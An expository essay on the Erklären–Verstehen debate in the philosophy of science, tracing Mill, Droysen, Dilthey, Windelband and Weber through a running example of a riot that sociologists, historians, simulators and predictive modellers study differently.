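# Explanation and understanding in the philosophy of science, from Dilthey to computational modelling

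## What is the difference between explaining something and understanding it?

Philosophers of the human sciences distinguish *Erklären* (explanation) from *Verstehen* (understanding). Explanation is an account of why something happened, usually one that shows the causes or general laws on which it depended. Understanding is a grasp of what an action, a text or a practice means. The human sciences (*Geisteswissenschaften*) are the humanities and social sciences, including history, law, literary study, anthropology and economics. Since the mid-nineteenth century, scholars have disagreed over whether these subjects should explain as physics does or whether the study of people calls for a separate kind of understanding. German historians and philosophers began the dispute, analytic philosophers took it up in the twentieth century, and it has since returned in arguments about computer models that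 predict well but that nobody can follow.

A riot can illustrate the dispute. One evening, a crowd gathers outside a police station and some people start throwing stones. A man on his way home from work stops to watch, and after ten minutes he throws a stone too. Four researchers later study the riot.

A sociologist wants to know what makes crowds turn violent. She compares the evening with a few hundred others and looks for causes, meaning conditions that made a difference to the outcome, such as heat, unemployment, or an arrest earlier in the day. Ideally she would find a law, a general statement that ties one kind of condition to one kind of outcome. For example, it might state that whenever a crowd of a certain size meets a certain number of police, violence follows, either always or in a fixed share of cases. She is interested in the man with the stone as one instance among thousands.

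A historian asks what joining the crowd meant to this man. He talks to him and to his neighbours, and learns that the police held the man's brother in that station last winter, and that in his street, staying indoors while the neighbours are out counts as taking a side. The brother's arrest is a reason, a consideration in light of which the man acted. Three beers may have helped cause the throw, but they were not a reason for it. Meaning here covers both what he took himself to be doing and what the people around him took it to be, whether revenge, loyalty, protest or just fun. To decide between these, the historian has to interpret, and hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, first of texts and later of all human expression. Its best-known idea is the hermeneutic circle, in which we understand the parts from the whole and the whole from the parts, and each reading revises the other.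 A stone through a window looks like vandalism until the historian learns that the crowd had come from a funeral, but he learns what sort of crowd it was from details like this, such as which windows nobody touched.

A programmer builds a model of the crowd, a simplified version that keeps only a few features of the situation. He gives each of several hundred imaginary people a rule for when to join, for example once enough others have. Then he runs a simulation, a computer program that applies the model's rules step by step to find out what follows from them. The result can surprise him, because two crowds that differ by one person may end the evening very differently.

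A data scientist collects records on ten thousand residents (age, address, earlier arrests, the movements of their phones) and a list of those who joined the riot. She uses these to train a learned predictive model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer fits to the data so that the function can predict new cases. Suppose it gave the man with the stone a probability of 0.8, and its forecasts mostly come true. If he asks why he scored so high, she may have no answer, because millions of parameters contributed. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, meaning that a person cannot know all the steps that matter to how a process reached its result. A large simulation can also be opaque, even to the programmer who wrote its rules. Even a model that anyone could follow might rely on patterns that nobody has shown to match what moves people to riot,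 a gap that the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

One researcher can do two of these jobs, and many social scientists do. The dispute began because some nineteenth-century writers thought only the sociologist's job was science.

### Mill, Comte and the science of society

Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who gave sociology its name, and John Stuart Mill in England both expected the study of society to become a science by adopting the methods of the natural sciences. Apel's *The erklären-verstehen controversy in the philosophy of the natural and human sciences* (1982) presents them, along with the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, as the chief targets of the German distinction between explaining and understanding.

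Mill defended the position most fully in the last book of *A System of Logic* (1843), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) counts as a classical statement of method for the "moral" sciences, his name for the human ones. He observed that physicists and astronomers had settled one subject after another to the satisfaction of everyone who studied the proof, while only the study of human beings remained a matter of vague and popular discussion. He proposed to remove "this blot on the face of science" by generalising the methods that had worked elsewhere and adapting them to this harder case.

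Mill argued that social phenomena are phenomena of human nature, produced by outward circumstances acting on masses of people. If the thoughts, feelings and actions of individuals follow fixed laws, then society must too. Mill knew that his argument depended on this condition, and he devoted a chapter to the objection that human action is not subject to causal laws.

Mill thought that knowledge of society could be good enough to guide policy even when it was too poor to predict events. A sociologist who cannot predict which town will riot next, for example, may still be able to tell a mayor how to make a riot less likely. Prediction is easier in astronomy because an astronomer deals with few causes, which change little and in known ways, whereas the circumstances that shape a society are innumerable and always changing. In Mill's view, the laws are equally certain in both cases, and the difficulty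 lies in the data. He also did not expect one policy to suit every country, any more than one medicine cures every patient.

Mill held that the effect of any complex set of social circumstances is exactly the sum of the effects of the circumstances taken singly. This assumption fits riots badly, because each person who joins a crowd alters what the next one will do, so nobody can work out the effect of ten newcomers by adding up ten separate effects. That is a reason for wanting simulations, but it does not count against Mill's larger claim, since simulated people follow rules too.

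### Droysen's answer

Johann Gustav Droysen (1808–1884), a historian of Alexander the Great and of Prussia, began lecturing on the theory of history in 1857. He printed an outline for his students, the *Grundriss der Historik*, in 1858 and published it about ten years later. In it he wrote that the essence of historical method is *forschend zu verstehen*, to understand by doing research. Assis shows in *What Is History For?* (2014) that Droysen had already used the phrase in 1855 to open his history of Prussian politics.

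Droysen distinguished three methods, where later writers usually speak of two: the speculative method of philosophers and theologians, the physical method, and the historical method. In the English version of his outline, *Principles of History*, their tasks are respectively "to find out, to explain, to understand". He included the speculative method because historians of his time were also defending themselves against philosophers. According to *Method and Meaning. Ranke and Droysen on the Historian's Disciplinary Ethos*, they objected to the ready-made schemes that philosophers imposed on the past.

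Droysen argued that we can understand other people because we are built the same way. People give outward form to what goes on inside them, and others can work back from that form to the inner process. When we hear a cry of anguish, for example, we feel something of the anguish. We understand plants, animals and stones only in part, in those respects that seem to fit our own categories of thought. Droysen also explicitly stated the hermeneutic circle, in which we understand a single utterance from the whole person and the whole person from the single utterance.

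Droysen said that historical research does not try to derive later events from earlier ones, or phenomena from laws. He argued that if earlier events logically necessitated later ones, history would have no room for freedom and responsibility, and so no moral content. This argument appeals to what we would lose if his view were false, and a determinist could accept that loss.

Droysen still gave causes a place in history. His historian first reconstructs the course of events by tracing their causal connections, then considers the conditions of place and time and the means available, among which Droysen counts the passions of individuals and the moods of the masses. Only then does the historian ask what the people involved willed, and what ideas they shared as members of a family, a people, a state or a church. For the riot, this would mean establishing the layout of the streets and the order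 of events before discussing loyalty. Droysen rejected only the last step, which deduces the throwing of the stone from a law about crowds. He described understanding as an immediate intuition in which soul blends with soul, and sceptics have criticised his successors for such language ever since. But he also wrote that he could not prove that he understood another person rightly or entirely, and that conscience stays closed to the researcher.

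Droysen's sharpest pages are in his review of Buckle's *History of Civilization in England*, printed in 1862. Buckle wanted to make history a science by demonstrating historical facts from general laws, and he approved of Comte's complaint that a heap of disconnected facts does not deserve the name of history. Droysen replied that nobody had ever mistaken a collection of dried plants for botany. One of Buckle's own laws was that progress depends on how successfully people investigate the laws of phenomena and how widely they learn the results. Droysen thought one could discover such laws by the dozen every day, and that they were no deeper than the saying that a people's consumption of soap measures its civilisation. This is a fair judgement of Buckle, but it does not show that nobody could find better laws.

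Droysen had a better argument, built on a formula from a thinker he admired. If A is everything a person is, has and does, then A = a + x, where a is what comes from country, people and age, and x is the person's own contribution. Statisticians may find that in some country twenty or thirty mothers in every thousand are unmarried. But each of these women has her own history, Droysen wrote, and he doubted that a single one would find comfort in learning that the statistical law explained her case. He held that her whole moral worth lay in the "vanishingly little x". He added that no intelligent person would deny the value of statistics, but that the question was how much to expect of them, since nobody turns to legal definitions of intellectual property to understand *Faust*.

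If the man with the stone were in her place, the data scientist's file would contain much of Droysen's a, the part of a person that circumstances account for. Mill can reply that x is only a name for the causes nobody has listed yet, and that it will shrink as records accumulate. Droysen doesn't prove him wrong. But even if the list of causes were complete, the woman could still complain that the rate, however accurate, doesn't show what she wants somebody to see about her own life.

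### What the two words hide

In everyday English there is hardly any contrast between explaining and understanding. A mechanic explains why the engine stalls, and if the explanation is good, the driver understands. Mill used the word this way when he hoped that social science would let us "understand by what causes" a country had become what it was. Droysen would have called that explaining. Philosophers of science now speak of scientific understanding, by which they mean grasping how a phenomenon depends on other things. The driver has some of that, and so does anyone who knows why there are tides. *Verstehen* in Droysen's sense is narrower, since it concerns what something means. The old slogan that the natural sciences explain while the humanities understand sounds absurd if the verbs have their ordinary sense, because physicists do understand the tides.

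The slogan also conflates three separate questions: whether people are a different subject matter from the rest of nature, whether studying them requires a different method, and whether studying them has a different aim.

In *Wittgenstein and the Autonomy of Humanistic Understanding*, Hacker distinguishes two groups among those who want one unified science. Some are reductionists. The logical behaviourists between the wars thought that statements about the mind reduce to statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave, and many philosophers today think that mental states are identical with brain states. Others make no such reduction and maintain only that explanations of human action have the same logical structure as those in natural science, with causes and underlying causal laws. Hacker places Mill and Comte in this second group. One may therefore grant that persons are very special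 and still deny that historians need a method of their own. Hacker defends the independence of the humanities, but he concedes that some uses of natural-scientific method on human beings are legitimate.

Droysen's position on subject matter is less settled than his reputation suggests. He opens the outline by saying that the human mind divides phenomena into nature and history, according to whether it attends more to their arrangement in space or to their succession in time. Yet a few paragraphs later he treats the kinship between human beings as decisive. Against Buckle, he defended a plurality of methods by comparing them to the senses: the eye can watch a string vibrate, but only the ear hears the tone. The comparison is good, but it supports less than he wanted. The eye and the ear perceive the same string, so a difference in method does not establish a difference in subject matter.

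Writers leave out the question of aim more often than the others, and the riot shows why it needs separate treatment. All four researchers study the same evening and the same people. The sociologist and the data scientist may even use the same records and statistical tests, but she wants to find the conditions that made a difference, while her colleague will be satisfied with an accurate forecast. The historian, too, can use police logs, a timetable and a table of arrests, and check them as strictly as anyone, but he wants an account that makes sense of the throw as something this man did, in that street, for reasons.

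One could therefore hold that human beings are made of the same stuff as everything else and that historians weigh evidence much as geologists do, but that historians aim at something geologists have no use for. Most of the Germans who took up the contrast after Droysen claimed more than this. Wilhelm Dilthey, who did more than anyone to spread it, started with the subject matter and tried to derive the method and the aim from it.

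## What did Dilthey think the human sciences understand?

Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) studied theology, wrote a biography of the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, and from 1882 held Hegel's former chair of philosophy in Berlin. Kant had asked what makes knowledge of nature possible. Dilthey wanted to ask the same about history, law, literature and society, and he called the project a critique of historical reason. He never finished it, and he changed his mind about its central point. Rudolf Makkreel distinguishes three phases in *Wilhelm Dilthey* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Dilthey first looked for inner explanations of mental life, then held that we understand mental life directly, and in his last decade concluded that we understand even ourselves only by interpreting what people have said, made and done. An objection to his view in one phase may therefore not apply to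 his view in another.

### What physicists leave out

In *Introduction to the Human Sciences* (1883), Dilthey adopted the name *Geisteswissenschaften* partly because the German translation of Mill's *Logic* had made it familiar. He had some reservations about it, because *Geist* means mind or spirit and he thought a person's mental life could be separated from the living body only by abstraction. He accused Mill and Comte of starting from a definition of science drawn from physics, and started instead from the disciplines as people practised them. He found three kinds of statement in them: reports of fact, theorems about regularities in some part of social life, and value judgements with the rules that go with them. So a jurist who argues about how a court ought to decide belongs to the human sciences as much as a historian of the court does.

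Dilthey distinguished the human sciences from the natural sciences by how we come to know their facts, not by the kind of object they study. Hamid (2016), in *Dilthey on the unity of science*, quotes Dilthey's later remark that "there exists no difference between natural and mental objects". We know bodies through the senses, but each of us knows thinking, feeling and willing from inside. Dilthey thought nobody could contest the independence of a science based on inner experience until somebody made Goethe's life more intelligible by deriving his passions and his poetry from the structure of his brain.

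Dilthey saw that it was not enough to say that mental facts cannot be derived from physical ones. Physicists cannot derive the look of blue from the frequency of blue light either, but they can still calculate with light. If mental events followed one another with fixed regularity, scientists could fit them into the system of nature just as they fit colours and tones. So Dilthey needed a stronger claim, that the relations among mental facts conflict with the mechanical order of nature. To support it, he appealed to the unity of consciousness and the spontaneity of the will. Like Droysen's appeal to freedom, this gives a determinist such as Mill no reason to agree.

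Another of Dilthey's arguments has lasted better, because it does not depend on free will. Physicists succeed by picking out a few aspects of things, such as mass and motion, and ignoring the rest. Dilthey called the resulting world of atoms and vibrations "a calculated and highly artificial abstraction" from what we experience. A physicist can work out the flight of the stone in the riot this way, but a historian who left out what the thrower wanted and feared would be leaving out what he set out to study. Makkreel, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dilthey, Wilhelm (1833–1911)* (1998), explains that Dilthey therefore contrasted abstraction, which singles out one fact and disregards the others, with analysis, which examines the parts of a complex whole while keeping them connected to it. Even an ordinary word like "thrifty" combines a trait of character with an economic situation,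 so a psychologist who removed the economic part would no longer be describing thrift.

This richness limits explanation, because the more facts an explanation has to connect, the narrower its scope. Dilthey expected that scholars might find causal laws of economic growth, of scientific progress or of literary development, but no law of human progress as a whole. He wanted to limit the reach of causal explanation in the human sciences but did not ban it, though readers who know only his slogan about explaining nature and understanding the mind often suppose that he did. He claimed only a "relative independence" for these sciences, and gave examples of how much they depend on the study of nature. Grammarians and music theorists rely on the laws of sound. Wars result from political decisions, but armies fight them with weapons, so the theory of war depends mainly on physical conditions and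 involves very little psychology. Hamid goes further and argues that Dilthey's whole account presupposes that the two groups of sciences are continuous, since physics and philology are both the work of living beings who use the same mental capacities.

### From laws of the imagination to description

In the 1880s Dilthey still hoped to find laws of the inner life. In his *Poetics* of 1887 he proposed three to account for what poets do with images. The first is exclusion, by which we drop the parts of a remembered image that have no value for us. The second is intensification, by which the remaining parts grow or shrink in strength. These two laws hold for everyone's memory. The third, completion, holds only for artists, for whom an outward image comes to express an inner meaning. A man remembering his childhood house may forget the wallpaper and enlarge the staircase, while a poet can make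 the staircase stand for everything he was afraid of.

These laws can't predict a line of verse. What a person drops or enlarges depends on what Dilthey called the acquired psychic nexus, the connected interests, values and memories that someone has built up over a life. It differs from person to person, and Dilthey came to think that it could only be described, because it develops gradually within a particular society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he backed away from purely psychological explanations after 1887 because the laws were too schematic. By 1892 he was describing how a portrait painter arranges a face around one dominant impression, stressing the telling features and neglecting the unimportant ones. He still used the three operations, but now treated them as the structure of an experience.

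Dilthey drew the general conclusion in 1894, in an essay translated into English as *Ideas Concerning a Descriptive and Analytic Psychology* (1977). He defines an explanatory science as one that brings a whole domain of phenomena under a causal system by means of a limited number of well-determined elements. Atomic physics was the model, and the associationist psychologists were trying to do the same for mental life by building up the mind from simple impressions and the links between them. Artur Morão, who translated the essay into Portuguese as *Ideias acerca de uma Psicologia Descritiva e Analítica* (2008), calls its motive polemical and says that Dilthey had noticed early how the success of the natural sciences tempted students of human affairs to copy their mechanistic assumptions.

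Dilthey argued that the senses give us things side by side and one after another, but never the causal connection between them. Natural scientists have to add that connection by hypothesis, and they can use mathematics and experiment to test one hypothesis against its rivals. His example is the Copernican hypothesis, which Kepler, Galileo, Newton and Foucault turned step by step into a theory beyond doubt. Dilthey complained that explanatory psychologists had borrowed this procedure without the means of testing ("Hypotheses, everywhere only hypotheses!"). One supposes that mental events merely accompany events in the nerves, another that all consciousness consists of sensations and feelings and that the will is an illusion, and no fact settles which is right.

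In mental life, he thought, there is no such gap to fill, because we experience the connections themselves. In his example, an ambitious person who is shy in public realises that his shyness stands in the way of something he badly wants, and gradually overcomes it. He feels his shyness holding back his ambition, and doesn't have to observe the two separately and then conjecture a force between them. Dilthey concluded that psychologists should start from the connected whole and distinguish its parts, whereas the associationists started from supposed parts and tried to assemble the whole. This is the reasoning behind the essay's best-known sentence, that we explain nature but understand mental life. He added that we explain by intellect alone, but understand with all the powers of the mind working together.

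Scholars disagree about when Dilthey introduced the distinction between explanation and understanding. Apel credits the terminology to Droysen's outline of 1858 and Dilthey's *Introduction* of 1883, while Makkreel says that Dilthey worked out the distinction in his essay of 1894. By 1883 Dilthey had separated the human from the natural sciences and used "understanding" as a name for what the human sciences seek, but he still expected to explain much of mental life by laws. He first set explaining and understanding against each other as two ways of knowing, with a reason for the difference, in 1894, so the later date is the right one for the famous contrast.

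### Ebbinghaus and Windelband

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, known for his experiments on memory, replied in 1896 with *Über erklärende und beschreibende Psychologie* ("On Explanatory and Descriptive Psychology"). He objected that Dilthey relied on hypotheses just as his opponents did, and that the two psychologies hardly differed. Dilthey answered that he had never meant to keep hypotheses out of psychology altogether, only out of its descriptive foundation. His original essay supports this. He wrote in its first chapter that it would be senseless to exclude hypothetical elements, since nobody can even trace a memory back to an earlier impression without an inference that goes beyond what is present.

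This reply meets the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves a harder question about the foundation. Dilthey counted an inference as a hypothesis if it fitted all the known facts but could not rule out other explanations. Suppose the shy man is convinced that ambition cured his shyness, when in fact it faded with age. His conviction would then be a hypothesis by Dilthey's definition. Dilthey could answer that we are certain only of how wanting, feeling and imagining are connected in general, not of every story we tell about ourselves. But historians' questions are nearly always about particular stories, so this answer would leave them with much less certainty than they need.

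The philosopher Lydia Patton raises a different difficulty in *Understanding, Psychology, and the Human Sciences*. She argues that if all knowledge of culture rested on the elements of inner experience, Dilthey would be building up a complex domain from simpler parts, which is how he had defined explanation. He also thought we can pick out an individual only within the larger connections of life, which makes the individual mind a strange foundation for that knowledge. Patton believes Dilthey noticed the tension. By 1910 he held that the human sciences cannot be reduced to any one of them, including psychology.

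Another attack came from the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband. In *Geschichte und Naturwissenschaft*, the address he gave on becoming rector of the university of Strasbourg on 1 May 1894, he proposed dropping the division into natural and human sciences. He thought psychology did not fit it, because psychology studies the mind but uses the methods of natural science. According to Patton (2015), in *Methodology of the Sciences*, he also denied that scientists could still rely on the inner perception that the old division took for granted. He proposed instead to sort the empirical sciences by the kind of knowledge they seek. Nomothetic sciences, which include physics and psychology, look for general laws, while idiographic sciences, modelled on history, describe the particular in its historically unique form.

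Windelband's scheme distinguishes the aim of a science from its subject matter, as the case of the riot requires, but it separates too sharply the search for laws and the description of individual cases, which researchers combine. Dilthey replied that many natural sciences have idiographic elements (a geologist may write the history of a single volcano, for example), while linguists and economists in the human sciences look for laws. He added that a description of something singular has meaning only within a framework of regularities. Calling that evening a riot, for instance, already involves comparing it with others. He thought the human sciences differ most in how they connect the general with the individual.

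Patton thinks Windelband and Dilthey were partly talking past each other, since Windelband wanted to classify the sciences and Dilthey wanted to know how researchers could cooperate. But they did disagree about whether understanding matters. Someone can describe a unique event in great detail and have no idea what it meant to anyone, so even a complete description was not enough for Dilthey.

### Lived experience, expression, understanding

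In his essay "The Rise of Hermeneutics" (1900), Dilthey gave up the idea that we can know even ourselves through inner experience alone. He argued that we are directly aware of our own states, but learn what is peculiar to us only by comparing ourselves with other people, whom we know from the outside, through signs that our senses take in. Understanding other people means grasping the inner life that those signs express, and he now thought that we have to understand ourselves in the same way. Dilthey thereby extended hermeneutics from texts to gestures and deeds.

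In *The Formation of the Historical World in the Human Sciences* (1910) and the drafts for its sequel, Dilthey described how lived experience (*Erlebnis*), expression and understanding are connected. A lived experience is a stretch of life as the person goes through it, with its thoughts, feelings and wishes still joined together. An expression gives part of this experience a lasting outward form. We understand an expression by working back from that form to what it expresses.

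Dilthey thought that some outward signs reveal more of a person's life than others. A judgement such as "two plus two equals four" has the same meaning whoever utters it, and reveals nothing about the speaker. An action reveals something about the person, though it isn't meant to. If someone picks up a hammer beside some nails and boards, we can assume that he wants to put them together, and in a large workshop we can guess that he is a carpenter, but we don't learn much more. Cries, confessions, letters and works of art, which Dilthey called expressions of lived experience, reveal the most. Throwing the stone at the police station is an action in this sense, and shows little more than that the man wanted to hit something.

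Suppose a week later the man writes to his brother, who is now in prison in another town. "They got your regards on Friday," he writes, and then asks about the food.

The lived experience is the evening as the man went through it, including the sight of the building, the memory of last winter, the anger, and the wish not to be the one neighbour who went home. Dilthey held that nearly every moment of consciousness contains some representing, feeling and willing at once, and that each experience leads on to others. In his own example, he is tired from overwork, looks through his files, worries about the unfinished manuscripts, and finds that he must go back to earlier experiences to describe the worry. The man's anger leads back to the winter in the same way.

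The letter is the expression, and it preserves only part of the evening. It can also contain more than the writer noticed. If he mentions three times that the neighbours saw him, a reader may learn something about his motives that he would not have found by examining himself. Dilthey said we should judge such expressions as truthful or untruthful rather than true or false. The man may be boasting, for example, even if every fact in the letter is correct.

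Understanding takes place at two levels. Anyone who grew up among letters has elementary understanding of them immediately. The reader knows, without a theory of the writer's mind, that this is a message from one person to another, that Friday is a day, and that people send regards out of politeness. Dilthey borrowed Hegel's term "objective spirit" for the stock of shared meanings that makes this possible, and he included very ordinary things in it. A child learns early what a square planted with trees is for, or why the chairs in a room stand as they do.

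But the brother never sent any regards. When the usual meaning doesn't fit, higher understanding is needed, and Dilthey thought it should proceed in a particular order. The interpreter first looks for a wider context that explains the phrase. Guards read prisoners' mail, so people who write to prisoners put things indirectly, and in that neighbourhood "giving someone your regards" may be a common phrase for getting even. The interpreter then considers the rest of the letter and whatever else the man wrote. Only if all this fails should the interpreter bring in claims about his psychology, for instance that he jokes when he is ashamed. For Dilthey, higher understanding depends on inductive inference, so it rests on evidence and can be wrong.

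Dilthey called the final stage of this work re-experiencing. Understanding works backwards, from the letter to the evening behind it. Someone who re-experiences then follows the events forward, from the winter arrest to the crowd and the throw, and sees each step lead to the next. Dilthey said that the reader of a lyric poem relives an experience the poet has put into the mouth of an ideal person, not the experience that prompted the poem, so he did not mean that the reader's mind reproduces the writer's.

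The same argument applies to law, which is further from psychology. A judge applying a statute that punishes anyone who takes part in a riot might have to decide whether it covers a man who watched for ten minutes and then threw one stone. The judge reads the provision alongside others on lawful assembly, damage to property and helping someone else commit an offence. Dilthey wrote that such a text expresses a relation among legal imperatives, a general way of regulating how people deal with each other, and not the moods of individual legislators. He said much the same about drama. In a play, we understand how plot, motif, mood and presentation fit together. The poet created this structure, but we can separate it from anything that went on inside him.

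### Was understanding a kind of empathy?

Many readers have taken Dilthey to mean that historians need only empathy to understand people. Some passages in his early work suggest this. In 1883 he described our knowledge of other minds as a transfer of our own inner life to the outside world. He wrote that we see copies of our inner life around us, much as someone who has looked into the sun goes on seeing its image wherever he looks. He thought one could justify this transfer as an inference by analogy. Re-experiencing, which he still ranked highest in 1910, also sounds much like empathy.

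But empathy could not have been the whole method, since neither the statute nor the play offers a mind for the reader to feel his way into. With letters too, Dilthey put psychology last. He also did not think highly of empathy as a feeling. In lectures on ethics in 1890 he treated the sympathy we catch from other people as superficial compared with the solidarity that comes from belonging together. In the essay of 1900 he required the understanding of something singular to be universally valid, which fellow feeling could not make it.

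Dilthey still gave causes a place in his late work. He described institutions, communities and individuals as "productive systems", which create values and meanings and sometimes achieve purposes, and he wanted to study what they produce before applying any causal analysis. To describe how individuals take part in history, he preferred to speak of "agency and suffering" rather than cause and effect. But he also said that natural conditions are at work throughout history, so he did not divide the world into a nature ruled by causes and a history ruled by freedom, though some of his sentences from 1883 suggest that division.

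Dilthey did not settle how understanding and causal explanation bear on each other in a single case. A historian can use the order of contexts to decide where to look, but two readings of the letter may still fit after the whole search. The man may have thrown the stone to avenge his brother, or he may have thrown it because the neighbours were watching, and thought of his brother afterwards. Both readings make sense of every line he wrote. Which motive made him throw it is a question about causes, and the sociologist Max Weber made that question part of understanding.

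## How did Weber join interpretation to causal explanation?

Max Weber (1864–1920) wrote on method after Dilthey and Windelband had set out their positions. In *Definition of Sociology*, the opening pages of his posthumous *Economy and Society* (1921–22), he described sociology as a science that interprets social action in order to give a causal explanation of its course and effects. Dilthey, by contrast, had wanted to study what people and institutions produce before applying any causal analysis. For Weber, a sociologist who has made sense of an action still has to show that the motive she found helped to produce it.

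Weber defined action as any behaviour to which the person attaches a subjective meaning, including a decision to hold back or to put up with something. Action is social if its meaning takes account of what other people do. If the man outside the police station stayed because the neighbours would notice him leaving, he was already acting socially during the ten minutes when he only watched. If he had flinched at a bang, he would merely have reacted. Weber admitted that nobody can draw a sharp line between action and mere reaction, and that much customary behaviour lies close to it.

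For Weber, the relevant meaning is the one the person has in mind, whether or not it is correct. He therefore separated sociology and history from jurisprudence, logic, ethics and aesthetics, whose practitioners look for valid meanings. Dilthey had placed jurisprudence and history together in the human sciences. For Weber, a judge who asks what the statute on riots requires is doing a different kind of work from a sociologist who asks what the crowd thought it required.

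### The woodcutter

When we watch a man swing an axe at a log, we see at once that he is chopping wood. Weber called this direct observational understanding. His other examples were understanding someone who says that twice two is four and seeing anger in a face. Explanatory understanding requires the motive, which places the action in a wider context of meaning. The woodcutter may be working for a wage, laying in firewood for himself, or chopping for recreation. He may also be working off a fit of rage, which Weber classed as an irrational but still understandable motive. Szántó (2021), in *Max Weber's Way from Social Economics to Sociology*, reduces the difference to two questions, what the person is doing and why.

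Weber's two sorts of understanding are harder to separate than his woodcutter example suggests. Weber said that a machine is unintelligible to anyone who doesn't know what people make it or use it for, and the same is true of an axe and a pile of logs. So even direct observation depends on some knowledge of people's usual purposes.

Weber held that sociology could look for motives without being a branch of psychology. If a merchant cancels a shipment because he calculates that it will lose money, his calculation makes the decision intelligible, and a theory of his mental processes would not make it more so. Psychology helps mainly with conduct that departs from such reasoning. The interpreter also does not need to have shared the experience. Weber repeated the saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar, though he thought that imagining oneself in Caesar's place helps a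 great deal.

### Why a good interpretation is only a hypothesis

Weber wrote that even the clearest interpretation remains "only a peculiarly plausible hypothesis" about causes until somebody tests it. People hide their real motives even from themselves, so the man's letter to his brother, even if honest, would not settle why he threw the stone. Acts that look the same may also have opposite motives. If two men throw stones side by side, one may be attacking the police while the other is a police informer protecting his cover. One person may also have several intelligible motives that conflict. The man may have wanted both to go home to his dinner and to stand with his street. Weber thought that often only the outcome shows which motive was stronger.

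Weber tested interpretations by the usual methods of empirical science, and he admitted that these seldom work well. Researchers can run experiments in only a few special cases, and they have statistics for some mass behaviour. Otherwise they must compare as many cases as they can find that are alike except for the motive in question. A historian of the riot might look for similar evenings in districts where hardly anyone knows the neighbours, and see whether men like this one still joined in. Often the historian can only run what Weber called an "imaginary experiment", removing one motive in thought and working out what would probably have happened. Weber used this procedure even though he considered it dangerous and uncertain.

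### Two kinds of adequacy

Weber turned these demands into two requirements. An interpretation is adequate at the level of meaning if, by our habitual ways of thinking and feeling, the motive and the act form a typical whole in which the motive makes sense as a ground for the act. It is causally adequate if experience shows a probability that the act will follow in such circumstances. Researchers can rarely put a number on that probability.

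Weber uses a sum to illustrate the difference between adequacy at the level of meaning and causal adequacy. The solution that is correct by our rules of arithmetic is adequate at the level of meaning. A causally adequate account would give the probability that people get the sum right or make one of the usual mistakes. Someone can know the rules without knowing this probability.

The idea of an adequate cause came from German legal theory. In *Kausalität, Wahrscheinlichkeit und Verstehen*, Neumann traces it to the physiologist Johannes von Kries, whose thoughts Weber said he had "plundered" for an essay of 1906. Lawyers had to decide who was to blame for an accident, although any accident has countless conditions. Kries imagined a coachman who falls asleep and loses his way, after which lightning kills his passenger. Had the coachman stayed awake, the carriage would have been somewhere else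 and the passenger would have lived. But lightning is just as likely to strike a carriage whose driver is awake, so Kries called the coachman's sleep an accidental cause of the death. Had the carriage overturned instead, the sleep would have been an adequate cause, because sleeping drivers make such accidents more likely in general, though not certain.

Weber applied this to history. Two shots set off street fighting during the unrest of 1848, but the historian Eduard Meyer thought that some other accident would have started it without them. Like the sleep in the lightning example, the shots hardly changed the probability of the outcome. By contrast, Meyer believed that a Persian victory at the battle of Marathon would have made a Greece under priestly rule far more likely.

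An interpretation can meet either requirement without the other, so there are four possible combinations. Weber gave examples of three, and the last example in the table comes from the riot.

| | A motive makes sense of it | No motive makes sense of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Experience shows a regularity** | Gresham's law: people keep the coins whose metal is worth more than their face value, and spend the others | Death rates, or the way fatigue sets in |
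| **Experience shows no regularity, or too little to tell** | Meyer's theory that the victories over Persia shaped Greek and later Western culture | "He threw the stone because the date was an odd number" |

Meyer's theory belongs in the lower row because the battle of Marathon happened only once. Weber thought that historians could check the theory directly only by looking at how the Persians behaved where they did win, as in Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor. He found it ingenious, and accepted that historians would have to rely heavily on its plausibility. He added that very many historical interpretations can't be checked even to this extent.

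### A regularity that nobody can interpret

Weber differs most from Mill in the upper right-hand cell. Mill would have been content with a reliable law, but Weber wrote that without adequacy of meaning, a regularity remains "an incomprehensible statistical probability", however uniform it is and however precisely we can calculate it.

Suppose the data scientist finds that residents who changed their ringtone in the month before the riot were four times as likely as others to throw something, and that the same is true in twenty other towns. A police chief could use the figure to decide where to send officers. Weber would accept it as a fact but would not call it understanding, because nobody can say what changing a ringtone has to do with throwing stones. Then a colleague listens to the phones and discovers that the new ringtone is the song of a football club whose supporters had fought with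 the police that spring. The figure is unchanged, but sociologists can now interpret the behaviour behind it as an expression of loyalty and resentment, and Weber would count the finding as a sociological generalisation.

Gresham's law is a similar case. Weber pointed out that people knew coins were disappearing before anyone formulated the law, and that without the interpretation "our need for causal understanding" would have gone unsatisfied. Interpretation also has a practical use, although Weber didn't argue this here. Someone who knows about the football club can guess that the ringtone will stop predicting anything once the supporters make peace with the police, while someone who has only the figure won't find out until the forecasts fail. Scholars, notably the sociologist Duncan Watts and his critics, still dispute how much weight this argument has against accurate prediction.

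Weber's examples for this cell mix two kinds of case. There is no motive behind death rates or rainfall, so a sociologist who doesn't find one hasn't failed. The ringtone figure concerned people's actions, and it was incomprehensible only until someone found the motive.

Weber considered regularities no less important when they could not be interpreted. He thought sociologists should treat them as conditions that help or hinder action, as a historian treats a flood. He allowed that research might one day find such regularities beneath conduct that now seems meaningful. His example was inherited biological differences, including those of "race", though he thought researchers had achieved little on this so far. If such influences were ever conclusively proven, sociologists would have to accept them as given, as they accept that people need food, and would go on interpreting action as before.

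### Ideal types and the stock-exchange panic

To find out which motives were at work, Weber recommended starting with a simplified case that may never have occurred. To analyse a panic on the stock exchange, the sociologist first works out what investors would have done if they had acted rationally, given their aims, and then attributes any difference from what they actually did to other causes, such as fear or error. Suppose a bank announces a loss that, on a rational estimate, makes its shares worth a tenth less, and the price halves by evening. The news and the wish not to lose money explain a fall of one tenth, and other causes must explain the rest.

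Weber called such a construction an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided picture of a kind of action or institution that exaggerates some features to make them clear and consistent. It is neither an average nor something to aspire to. Weber compared it to a physical reaction calculated for an absolute vacuum, and he thought that sharper and less realistic types were more useful. Programmers who simulate crowds do something similar when they give every simulated person one clear rule. Dilthey had complained that physicists replace experience with an abstraction, but Weber made abstraction a tool for studying people, provided the researcher keeps comparing the result with what people actually did.

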